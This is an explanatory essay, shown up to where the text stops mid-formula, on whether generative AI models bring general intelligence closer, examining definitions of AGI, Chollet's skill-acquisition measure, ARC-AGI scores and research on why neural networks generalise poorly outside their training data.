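# Do generative AI systems bring general intelligence closer? The argument from generalisation

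## What the critics claim, and what the words mean

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of data, such as text, computer code or images, how to produce more data of the same kind. The best known are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the breadth of human intelligence, though researchers differ over what that breadth consists of. Some AI companies hope to reach AGI through generative models. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the arrival of AGI to his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, 2026).

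Some researchers think that generative models, however useful, do little to bring general intelligence closer because they generalise poorly. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. The critics say these models do well on cases close to their training data and fail on cases further away from it. Some also say that the money now going into such models slows down the research that might solve the problem.

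### Four claims inside one argument

The critics' argument contains four claims:

1. General intelligence requires coping with real novelty, that is, with situations for which nobody prepared the system.
2. Generative models cope with novelty badly.
3. Scaling them up, with more data and more computing power, will not cure this.
4. Concentrating money and people on them delays whatever would.

Different evidence bears on each of these claims, and many people accept some and reject others.

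The claim about novelty has the widest support. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine learning, wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that intelligence means dealing with possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated". In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that publishes tests for AI systems, similarly lists novelty and ambiguity among the demands that real-world tasks place on AI agents. The claim can still be disputed, because a system whose training covered nearly everything it would ever meet would rarely need to handle novelty, and that would be good enough for many practical purposes.

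The claim that generative models handle novelty badly is empirical and quickly goes out of date. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, said in April 2026 that the top models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026), he also said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. So Chollet accepted the first two claims and left the one about scaling open to test. Live Science reported that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with neutral test software and 99.9% with specialised software. The April figure is therefore no longer evidence about the best current models. But ARC Prize's organisers warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the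 puzzles, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic.

The claim about scaling is a forecast, and it does not follow from the weakness of present models. A weakness can shrink or persist as models grow. It can also disappear after a change in training method that is neither plain scaling nor a departure from generative models. This last case causes much of the confusion, because defenders can count it as a success for generative AI and critics can count it as proof that scaling alone was not enough.

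The claim that generative AI delays general intelligence needs a further premise about what the same money and people would otherwise be doing. Someone could accept everything the critics say about the models and still think the new data centres will serve whatever approach comes next.

### How much follows

Critics also differ over how strong a conclusion to draw. Some say that generative models have brought no progress towards AGI. Others see progress but think it will stop before reaching AGI, and still others expect the models to become one useful component of a larger system.

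The no-progress view appears in its starkest form on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how soon AGI might come, among other topics. The post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", begins with learning speed. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years' worth of play against itself to reach the top league. The author generously assumes that a human professional has played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. By that estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

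Supplying the machine with 2,500 times more experience will not help, the author continues, and gives five reasons:

- The electricity is not there. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already have would take about five times the world's annual electricity supply.
- Models cannot learn from video in the way they learn from text, and more computing power does not fix that.
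- For many skills the data do not exist. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for instance.
- Real skills involve adapting to change on very little data.
- Even where text is abundant, the author could find no case of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any academic field.

A companion post on the same forum, dated 22 November 2025, lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its author says language models have made no progress on any of them.

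These reasons vary in quality. The AlphaStar figure measures how much practice one game-playing system needed, not how well a language model handles unfamiliar cases. Ord's calculation shows a limit on only one way of scaling, and a commenter under the post noted that much recent progress seems to have come from better algorithms. The claim about novel ideas covers only models up to November 2025, and one counterexample would disprove it. The same commenter, who has a doctorate in philosophy, offered a possible one. He said Claude had raised a clever objection to one of his ideas, and he was fairly sure the objection was not in the literature. This evidence is anecdotal, but the original claim rested on not having heard of any counterexamples.

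The author also takes a more absolute position in the comments than in the post. In the comments, the author calls language models "just another narrow AI", no closer to generality than a Go program, but in the post accepts that the last ten years may have brought a little progress. The author puts the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, which even a sceptical commenter thought was far too confident.

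*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. It concludes that progress has been rapid but that a substantial gap remains. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, is a co-author, so a critic can accept that the models have improved.

The commenter on *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* comes closest to the component view. He doubts that any realistic amount of scaling will produce AGI, and his median estimate for its arrival is 25 years away. But he observes that much the same learning techniques have worked on images, language, code, board games and proteins, and he thinks they might be a big part of how someone eventually builds a general system. Each of these positions would take different evidence to refute. A clear gain on a good measure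 of generalisation would refute "no progress". Refuting "not enough" would require evidence that the missing abilities had appeared. The component view is hard to refute until its holders say what the other components are.

### What a current system is made of

Critics often argue against "next-word predictors", a term that fits the first stage of building a current system fairly well but is a rather poor description of the finished product.

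Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text through it, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that penalty. The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. After pretraining, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

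Next, developers usually train the network on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions in the same style. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scorer grades each attempt. The scorer may be a program that checks a mathematical answer, a set of tests for computer code, or a second model that predicts how people would rate the reply. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. A high-scoring solution need not appear in the original text, so RL can take a model beyond imitating that text, but only on tasks for which somebody can build a scorer.

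In most products the weights stay fixed after that. The system can still adapt within a session by using material in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. It can also use more computation on a hard question, called test-time compute, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by making several attempts and choosing among them. Engineers also surround the model with software, often called a harness, that gives it tools such as web search, a place to run code and files for notes. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is an agent. The gap between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% shows how much the harness can matter.

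When critics say that a generative model fails at something, it matters whether they tested the pretrained network, the model after RL, or the whole assembly. It also matters how much credit the assembly deserves. Hendrycks and colleagues take the stricter view, describing long prompts as a workaround for the lack of lasting memory and web search as partly a workaround for unreliable recall. They warn that such "capability contortions" create a brittle illusion of generality. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the opposite view from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. He regards predicting the next word as a special task because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, and he counts calling on other software as another way language opens up wider abilities. Users with a job to do will mostly side with him, but the stricter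 accounting is more useful for finding out what is still missing.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

"Generalises poorly" needs a more exact meaning before anyone can test it. Suppose the training examples come from some source P, which produces pairs of a question x and a correct answer y. In statistics P is a probability distribution: it fixes how often each kind of example turns up. Let f be the trained model, and let L be 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The model's expected error in distribution is

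err(f, P) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

E stands for the average over all the examples that P could produce, including those that never came up in training. Now let the test questions come from a different source Q. The expected error out of distribution is

err(f, Q) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

Suppose a model that adds numbers gets 1% of two-digit sums and 20% of three-digit sums wrong. If P consists of 90% two-digit and 10% three-digit sums, the error under P is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If Q reverses those proportions, the same model's error under Q is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%. If Q instead consists of six-digit sums, which P never produces, the 2.9% figure puts no limit on the error under Q. That error could be zero if the model has learned the general procedure for addition, or close to 100% if it has learned something that only works on short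 numbers.

In practice, outsiders seldom know what P is for a language model. The training text is vast and mostly unpublished, and RL adds further tasks. A question that looks new may have a near-copy in the data, a problem known as contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar but distinct ones. This guards against memorised answers but still leaves the test quite close to P.

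Developers can also reduce failures by widening P, adding training data of the kinds the model handled badly. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* does not count this as progress in generalisation, because the model can do more only because it was trained on more. This seems right as a definition. Whether it matters in practice depends on how much of the world developers can include in P. The critic's better arguments on this point are the missing therapy recordings and the skills that keep changing.

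A test can fall outside P in several ways, which place different demands on a model. It can combine familiar parts in new ways, as when a system that can follow "walk twice" and "jump" is given "jump twice" for the first time. Researchers call success at this "compositional generalisation". A test can also use longer problems, like the six-digit sums, which require the same procedure but more steps.

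New rules are harder in a different way, since old habits now give wrong answers. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. New domains change the subject matter, as when a model trained mainly on text and code has to help a factory worker with a machine that hardly anyone has written about. Success in one of these directions is weak evidence of success in the others, and people who argue over whether models "can generalise" often have different directions in mind.

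### What would count as AGI

The remaining term is AGI, and the choice of definition can settle the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate scales. On his account, AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less, something today's models do not do. Todd (2026), in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a DeepMind scale on which current systems count as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI.

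OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system needs to handle novelty only as far as paid work requires it. If developers could cover most jobs by training on enough examples of them, a system that generalised rather badly could still qualify, and generative models would bring AGI closer with each occupation they learned. Critics would have to reply that jobs change too quickly for this to work. The definition also leaves much unspecified, including how much physical work counts towards "most". In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

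Legg and Hutter had set out something far more abstract. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact they picture an agent π that acts in an environment μ and receives rewards from it, and they write V(π, μ) for the total reward that the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

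Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, which they regard as part of intelligence.

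Deep Blue scores very low on this scale. It gets a high reward in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and it gets little reward in almost all others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

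Legg and Hutter's definition gives some support to both sides of the argument about generative models. Under it, an agent gains little from a stock of facts about the human world. It scores well by finding the pattern in an unfamiliar environment from the rewards it receives, which is close to what the critics say is missing. But the definition covers only behaviour and ignores how the agent works inside, so a model with frozen weights that adapts through its prompt gets full credit for adapting, for as long as the prompt can hold the history. A language-model agent that does this even moderately well would rank far above Deep Blue, which is progress of a sort, contrary to the no-progress view. It is impossible to say how far the agent would still have to go, because the score depends on K, which nobody can compute, and the scale sets no threshold for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter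 were not even sure that human beings would score especially well.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, define AGI by comparison with people, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They gave each ability a weight of 10% and adapted the kind of tests psychologists use on people.

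| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By this definition, generative models brought AGI closer between 2023 and 2025, but the gains were uneven. Ten of the thirty points gained came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Seven came from on-the-spot reasoning, the category closest to the critics' concern, which covers new problems that learned routines cannot solve. In that category, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning, only half the points for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples), and none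 for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone). Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what they learn.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are a choice. A simple sum can also mislead, because a system with no lasting memory could score 90% and still be badly impaired. The scoring relies on human judgement, so two graders could reach different totals. GPT-5 is also no longer a recent model. In August 2026 the project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which leaves open whether later systems would also score zero for adaptation and lasting memory.

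## How Chollet's measure separates skill from the ability to learn new skills

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their percentages by adding up what a system can do. François Chollet, who created the neural network toolkit Keras, had already argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that what a system can do is a poor guide to its intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a generative model could get better at almost every task people care about without becoming more intelligent.

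### How developers buy skill

We can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but we cannot infer the same about a machine. In the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet recalls that the computer pioneer Allen Newell proposed chess as a goal for AI in the 1970s. Playing chess well seemed to require perception, reasoning and memory. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but taught researchers little about human intelligence, because building a machine that could only play chess turned out to be easier than building a mind.

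Developers can make a program skilled without giving it any ability to learn, either by writing the knowledge into it or by supplying so much data that few situations are new to it. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores an almost endless list of game situations, each with the right move, and looks up the closest match. It could play a video game better than any human, but would lose that advantage if the rules changed slightly. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, calls this "buying" skill. Exams have the same weakness when used to test AI, because their writers assume that candidates have not already read the questions and answers.

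Chollet concludes that intelligence lies in the process that produces skills, not in the skills themselves. In his keynote at the AGI-24 conference in August 2024 (transcribed by Metacast), he compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company. The network connects places chosen in advance, whereas the company can connect new places when the need arises.

The 2019 paper adds that a test should be new to the developers as well as to the system, a condition people often overlook. If a programmer foresaw a situation and wrote in the response, the program may handle it perfectly the first time it occurs, but the programmer did the generalising.

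### The formula

Chollet measures information the way Legg and Hutter measure complexity, by the length of the shortest program that produces something. This approach is called algorithmic information theory. A million alternating zeros and ones contain very little information because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses contain about a million bits because the shortest program that prints them is almost certainly about as long as the list itself.

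The information in one thing can also be measured relative to another. Someone who has the first edition of a novel needs only a short list of corrections to produce the second, so the second edition contains little information relative to the first. H(s) denotes the information in s, which Legg and Hutter call K(s), and H(s | t) denotes the length of the shortest program that produces s given t.

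Chollet treats the ability to do a task as a program too. Let S be the shortest program that reaches some chosen level of skill on the test. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training exercises. His terms are then:

- Generalisation difficulty is H(S | T, the system's starting state) / H(S). It is the share of the solution that neither the exercises' simplest solution nor the system's built-in knowledge gives away.
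- Priors are (H(S) − H(S | the system's starting state)) / H(S), or the share of the solution that the system contains before training begins.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training. For each batch of data, one works out how many bits of S it would supply beyond what the system already knows, then adds up the batches and divides by H(S). Irrelevant data count for nothing.
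- The scope is the set of tasks over which one wants to measure intelligence.

In simplified form,

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ].

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over the different courses of training that a system might receive.

Two imaginary warehouse robots, A and B, have to learn to pack boxes. S is 1,000 bits long, and each robot has 100 of those bits built in, so its priors are 0.1. The simplest solution to the practice boxes, together with the built-in knowledge, leaves 400 bits of S unspecified, so generalisation difficulty is 0.4. Robot A learns everything useful from its practice and reaches the required skill once it has received the missing 900 bits. Its score is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4.

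Robot B takes in less than a quarter of what each practice session offers, so it has to repeat the same lessons. It has received 3,900 relevant bits by the time it packs as well as A, and its score is 0.4 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1. A customer would see no difference in their work, but A is four times as intelligent by Chollet's measure. If B's developers wrote the whole solution into it, or let it practise on the test boxes, its generalisation difficulty and score would both fall to zero.

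### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Chollet also ranks systems more loosely, by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program made of fixed if-then rules does not generalise at all. Local generalisation means handling "known unknowns", the kinds of variation that developers anticipated and covered thoroughly in the training data. An image classifier that recognises a cat it has never seen, in unfamiliar light, generalises locally. Most local generalisation happens within the training distribution or very close to it.

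Broad generalisation covers situations that nobody anticipated within one wide domain. Chollet's example is a household robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means adapting to new kinds of situations with little or no new data. He finds it only in humans and, to a lesser degree, some other animals.

Chollet illustrates the gap with a moon landing. A neural network trained by trial and error might need thousands or millions of launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. This somewhat overstates people's advantage, because rocket engineers inherit several centuries of physics, which his formula would count as experience, and early lunar programmes still lost many probes. But the contrast is real, because the engineers could use laws that other people had found by studying planets and falling objects.

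### Language models as stores of programs

In the AGI-24 talk, Chollet put language models somewhat above plain memorisation and well below intelligence. He used addition to illustrate four stages. At the first, a system stores isolated facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4. At the second, it organises many such facts so that it can estimate nearby sums, though less accurately the further they are from the stored examples. At the third, it has the exact procedure, which works for numbers of any length. At the fourth, which Chollet calls intelligence, it devises such a procedure itself when it meets a new problem. He placed the language models of 2024 between the second and third stages.

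Chollet argues that training fills a language model with millions of small routines for processing text. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him calling such a model a "repository of vector programs". The prompt works as an address, and the model fetches the routine stored there and runs it on the input. Chollet sums this up as "memorize, fetch, apply". With the right training data, he says, a model can reach any level of skill at any task, but it cannot pick up a new skill on the spot. A system that could do so would have to combine old routines into a new one suited to the problem.

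One of his examples is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could decode messages with shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with other shifts, such as 13. Someone who understood the procedure could use any shift. Thirteen is an odd choice, though, because internet forums have used that shift for decades to hide spoilers. Another example is the question of whether ten kilos of steel are heavier than one kilo of feathers. For some months after its release, ChatGPT replied that they weigh the same, which is correct for the familiar trick question about one kilo of each.

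Chollet acknowledged that newer models probably handled many of his examples already. He attributed this to patching, estimating that companies employed between 10,000 and 30,000 people to write training data, partly in response to models' failures. That would be a clear case of skill gained from added training data rather than from a better ability to learn. The patching explanation also makes his account harder to test, since a failure confirms it and a later success can always be attributed to a patch.

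Chollet's boldest claim is that a model's performance depends entirely on how familiar a task is and not at all on how complex it is. This is also hard to test, because someone would have to measure familiarity without looking at how well the model did, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Complex problems tend to be rarer than simple ones, so unfamiliarity and complexity often predict the same failures.

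The line between fetching and combining is not very sharp either. Deep Learning with Python gives the example of a user who asks a model how to sort a list and tells it to answer like a pirate. According to the book, the model retrieves its knowledge of sorting, then applies a routine for changing the style. That already combines two stored things, though in a simple way. Yet Chollet writes that language models are "entirely incapable" of combining functions. It would be more defensible to say that they combine routines in shallow or familiar ways and fail when a problem needs a long or unusual combination.

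In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Chollet changed part of his account after its results on his ARC-AGI puzzles persuaded him that it showed "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve new problems. His description of models as static stores now applies mainly to pretrained models that answer directly. GPT-6 Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 scores in September 2026 make that description even harder to apply to a modern system as a whole, including its reasoning and tools.

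### Program search with learned intuition

As a remedy, Chollet proposes having the system write a new program for each new problem, an approach called program synthesis. Researchers give a computer a set of basic operations and a few example inputs with their correct outputs, and the computer tries combinations of operations until one turns every input into its output. Two or three examples can be enough. A neural network usually needs far more, because it works by adjusting a curve to fit many data points.

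The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 50 operations to choose from at each step, there are 50^10, or about 98 million billion, ten-step programs. A computer checking a billion per second would need about three years to try them all. Each extra step multiplies the time by 50.

Chollet wants to use neural networks to narrow the search. He thinks people solve problems in much the same way. A chess player calculates only a few promising moves and ignores the rest, relying on intuition built up over many games. If a trained network could pick out the three most plausible operations at each step, there would be only 3^10 = 59,049 ten-step programs left to check. The network does not have to be reliable, because the computer runs every candidate program on the examples and discards those that fail. But the system could still fail on a problem if the network leaves out an operation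 that the solution needs.

Chollet bases this proposal on a distinction between two kinds of abstraction. The first groups things by overall similarity, as when people recognise a beetle. He thinks neural networks are very good at this. The second matches things that have exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and could share one function. He thinks reasoning depends on this second kind and that networks are poor at it. In the system he imagines, networks would also turn raw images into objects that programs can handle, and every useful program would go into a shared library so that no system had to solve the same problem twice. The library depends on what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, the assumption that the world looks endlessly varied but consists of a fairly small number of elements in different combinations.

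Chollet presents neural networks and program search as complementary, so his view is close to that of people who expect generative models to be one component of a larger system. At AGI-24 he praised, among other examples, the work of Ryan Greenblatt, who had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each ARC puzzle and used a separate checker to test them. In his textbook chapter, Chollet also counts searching through chains of reasoning in ordinary language as a form of adaptation during the test. If that is right, AI companies have already adopted part of his remedy while still building on language models.

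### Objections to the measure

A system can be very capable yet learn very inefficiently. Robot B packs boxes as well as A does, and most customers would not care how long it took to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet would reply that he is measuring something other than usefulness. He calls skill without adaptation "cognitive automation" and says it could transform nearly every industry. This is a good defence of the measure, but it limits what critics can conclude from it. A model could fall far short of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans", and still meet OpenAI's criterion of doing most paid work.

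Chollet's use of "efficiency" has also broadened. His 2019 formula counts only information, and he left computing power, time and energy for later extensions. He was using the broader meaning when he objected that o3 had cost more than $20,000 per puzzle at its highest setting. Both kinds of efficiency are desirable, but a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

Natural selection has shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and one could call that history training data. Chollet's definition of priors covers this inheritance. He counts the useful knowledge present at the start, however long it took to accumulate. To compare people and machines fairly, he proposes tests that rely only on "core knowledge", such as a basic grasp of objects, numbers and geometry, which he takes to be innate in people and which developers may build into their systems.

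If a child's score does not take evolution's failed attempts into account, a defender of language models can ask evaluators to count only learning after pretraining and treat the finished weights as priors. The measure would still account for the relevant knowledge in the weights, but not for the enormous waste involved in acquiring it. Chollet could allow this and still insist on tasks whose solutions are not in the weights. But evaluators would then be measuring how well the finished model adapts, and learning poorly during pretraining would no longer be an argument against it.

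Like Legg and Hutter's score, Chollet's depends on a quantity that no program can compute for every string, in this case H, the length of the shortest program that prints the string. If a program could compute H, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose H is more than a million bits. But that string's H would then be small, because a short program prints it, which is a contradiction. Chollet uses the formula as a guide to designing tests. Evaluators can hold prior knowledge and training examples roughly constant, set new tasks, and see who solves more of them. This is reasonable, and scientists often work with quantities they can only estimate. But a score on ARC-AGI, or on any other test, is not a value of the formula, and how well it tracks the formula depends on how well the designers controlled for what the system already knew.

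The broadest objection is that generality is always relative to some set of tasks. Majumdar (2026) argues this formally in *The Relativity of AGI*. In his framework, calling an agent AGI requires specifying a family of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score success and what resources the agent may use. The main proof considers an agent that does better on one task than on another, with the pass mark set between its two scores. The agent qualifies as AGI if the test contains only the task it does better on, but fails if the test contains only the other. A further theorem shows that, across all possible mixes of a finite list of tasks, the agent's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task.

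Majumdar's proof does not support his further claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's generality. If an agent may fail on at most 5% of tasks, the proof makes a task it fails account for more than 5% of the mix. A smaller change is enough only if the agent already fails some of the time. An agent that fails on 4.9% of tasks would exceed the limit after a change of about 0.1%, but one that fails on 1% would need a change of about 4%.

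Chollet can accept most of this because his definition of intelligence includes a scope. In his 2019 paper, he rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure intelligence across every possible task and chose the range of tasks that matter to humans. Majumdar cites the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data. But the possible patterns do not all occur equally often in the world. If the kaleidoscope hypothesis is even roughly true, some learners will be better than others across most of what people encounter.

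But the choice of scope can determine which system scores higher. Suppose one system scores 2 on visual puzzles and 0.5 on legal drafting by Chollet's formula, while another scores 0.5 and 1.5. With equal weights, the first system wins by 1.25 to 1. If legal drafting gets three-quarters of the weight, the second wins by 1.25 to about 0.88. Human life includes both kinds of task, and Chollet's formula does not fix how much each should count.

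## Why a model trained to predict data might fail outside that data

Chollet describes language models as stores of routines, but he needs to explain why training would fill a network with routines for familiar cases when a general rule would serve better. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which start from the fact that training reduces a model's errors on data from the training source, P, and never measures its errors on other data.

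### Many rules fit the same data

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, recalls that in 1997 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, with one input for each digit. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, trained the networks only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. They then copied even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111), a network would answer 14 (1110). Adding more units or layers did not help.

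"Copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" give identical answers for every even number, so the training data fit both rules equally well. The networks learned the second rule because training changes a weight only if some signal passes through it. The input for the last digit was always 0, so it sent no signal and its weights kept their random starting values. The output for the last digit learned to always give 0.

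Marcus concluded that such networks can fill in gaps within a "training space", the region around their examples, but cannot go beyond it. Marcus (2003) places copying among the functions that give every input in their domain a different output. These functions are hard to learn from examples, because a learner that sees 6 go to 6 learns nothing about 7 unless it already suspects a general rule.

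Marcus has since applied the argument to language models. R&D World quotes him saying at the Royal Society in October 2025 that these systems often struggle outside their training data, and that he had written about this in 1998. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he attributes the problem to the "localism" of training, apparently meaning that each example mostly improves the network's answers to similar cases.

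In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) repeated the copying task with the 32 five-digit binary numbers. They trained networks on the 16 even numbers, which end in 0, and tested them on the 16 odd numbers, which end in 1. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight from every input to every output, copied 12% of the odd numbers on average. A convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position, copied 100%, because what it learned about copying a 1 in other positions also applied to the last digit. Engineers had used this design for decades to recognise objects anywhere in an image.

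Mitchell and Bowers did the same with a task that Marcus and his colleagues had given to seven-month-old infants. The learner has to tell ABA sequences such as "ga ti ga" from ABB sequences such as "ga ti ti", and the test uses words absent from training. The fully connected network scored 45%, no better than chance, and a network that shared weights between words scored 100%.

These results refute the claim that no neural network can generalise outside its training space. But Marcus had already granted that convolution solves problems in which something keeps its identity as it moves. He objected that nobody had a general solution. In both experiments, the designers identified the relevant symmetry and built it in, so by Chollet's standard they did some of the generalising.

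Mitchell and Bowers also point out that people start with an advantage, because they see at once that the input and the output are both rows of digits in the same order. If every position used its own arbitrary symbols and the output came in a shuffled order, people would struggle with an unfamiliar symbol too. Representation also matters for networks. In *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), learners that gave each item its own input could not extend the idea of "two identical items" beyond their training set, while learners that described items by overlapping features could partly do so. Language models use overlapping descriptions, so Marcus's original experiment is a poor guide to them.

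### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test cases resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. On new pictures with the same layout, all three rules would score equally well. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

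Similar failures occur in practice. Image classifiers often miss a cow on a beach because most cows in their training photographs stood on grass. One network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had largely learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, in some cases from a metal token in the image. It predicted pneumonia partly from how common the disease was at each hospital, and did badly on scans from new hospitals.

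Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were telling the paints apart by smell. So a tendency to take shortcuts does not by itself rule out general intelligence.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, explain why a learner might prefer a shortcut to the real rule. They consider an idealised learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits its examples. Suppose the true rule takes k bits to write down and the learner has seen n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new cases from the same source is at most

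(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this gives (693 + 3) / 100,000, or about 0.7%. The guarantee holds whether the learner has found the true rule or a shorter substitute, but only for data from the same source.

In one example from Yang and colleagues, the learner has to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If it trains on every string of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing those two strings can take less space than describing how to check the pattern, so a learner that looks for the shortest rule may choose the list and then reject 000111. Real training does not search for the shortest rule, but they cite evidence that it tends to find simple ones.

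Cao (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, argues that language models still often rely on shortcuts such as keywords and memorised answers, because examples that encourage them reduce the training loss efficiently. Cao proposes detecting those examples by the changes they would make to the model's weights, then altering their influence. Shortcut learning has the best experimental support of all the proposed mechanisms, but that support shows only that a model could score highly on familiar kinds of question by using a shortcut. To find out whether a particular model does so, researchers need tests that change a familiar task and keep everything else the same.

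### How much accuracy carries over

Learning theorists have tried to calculate how much worse a rule can get when the source of the data changes. The best-known result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* in 2010. For a yes-or-no task, a rule h, a training source P and a test source Q,

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

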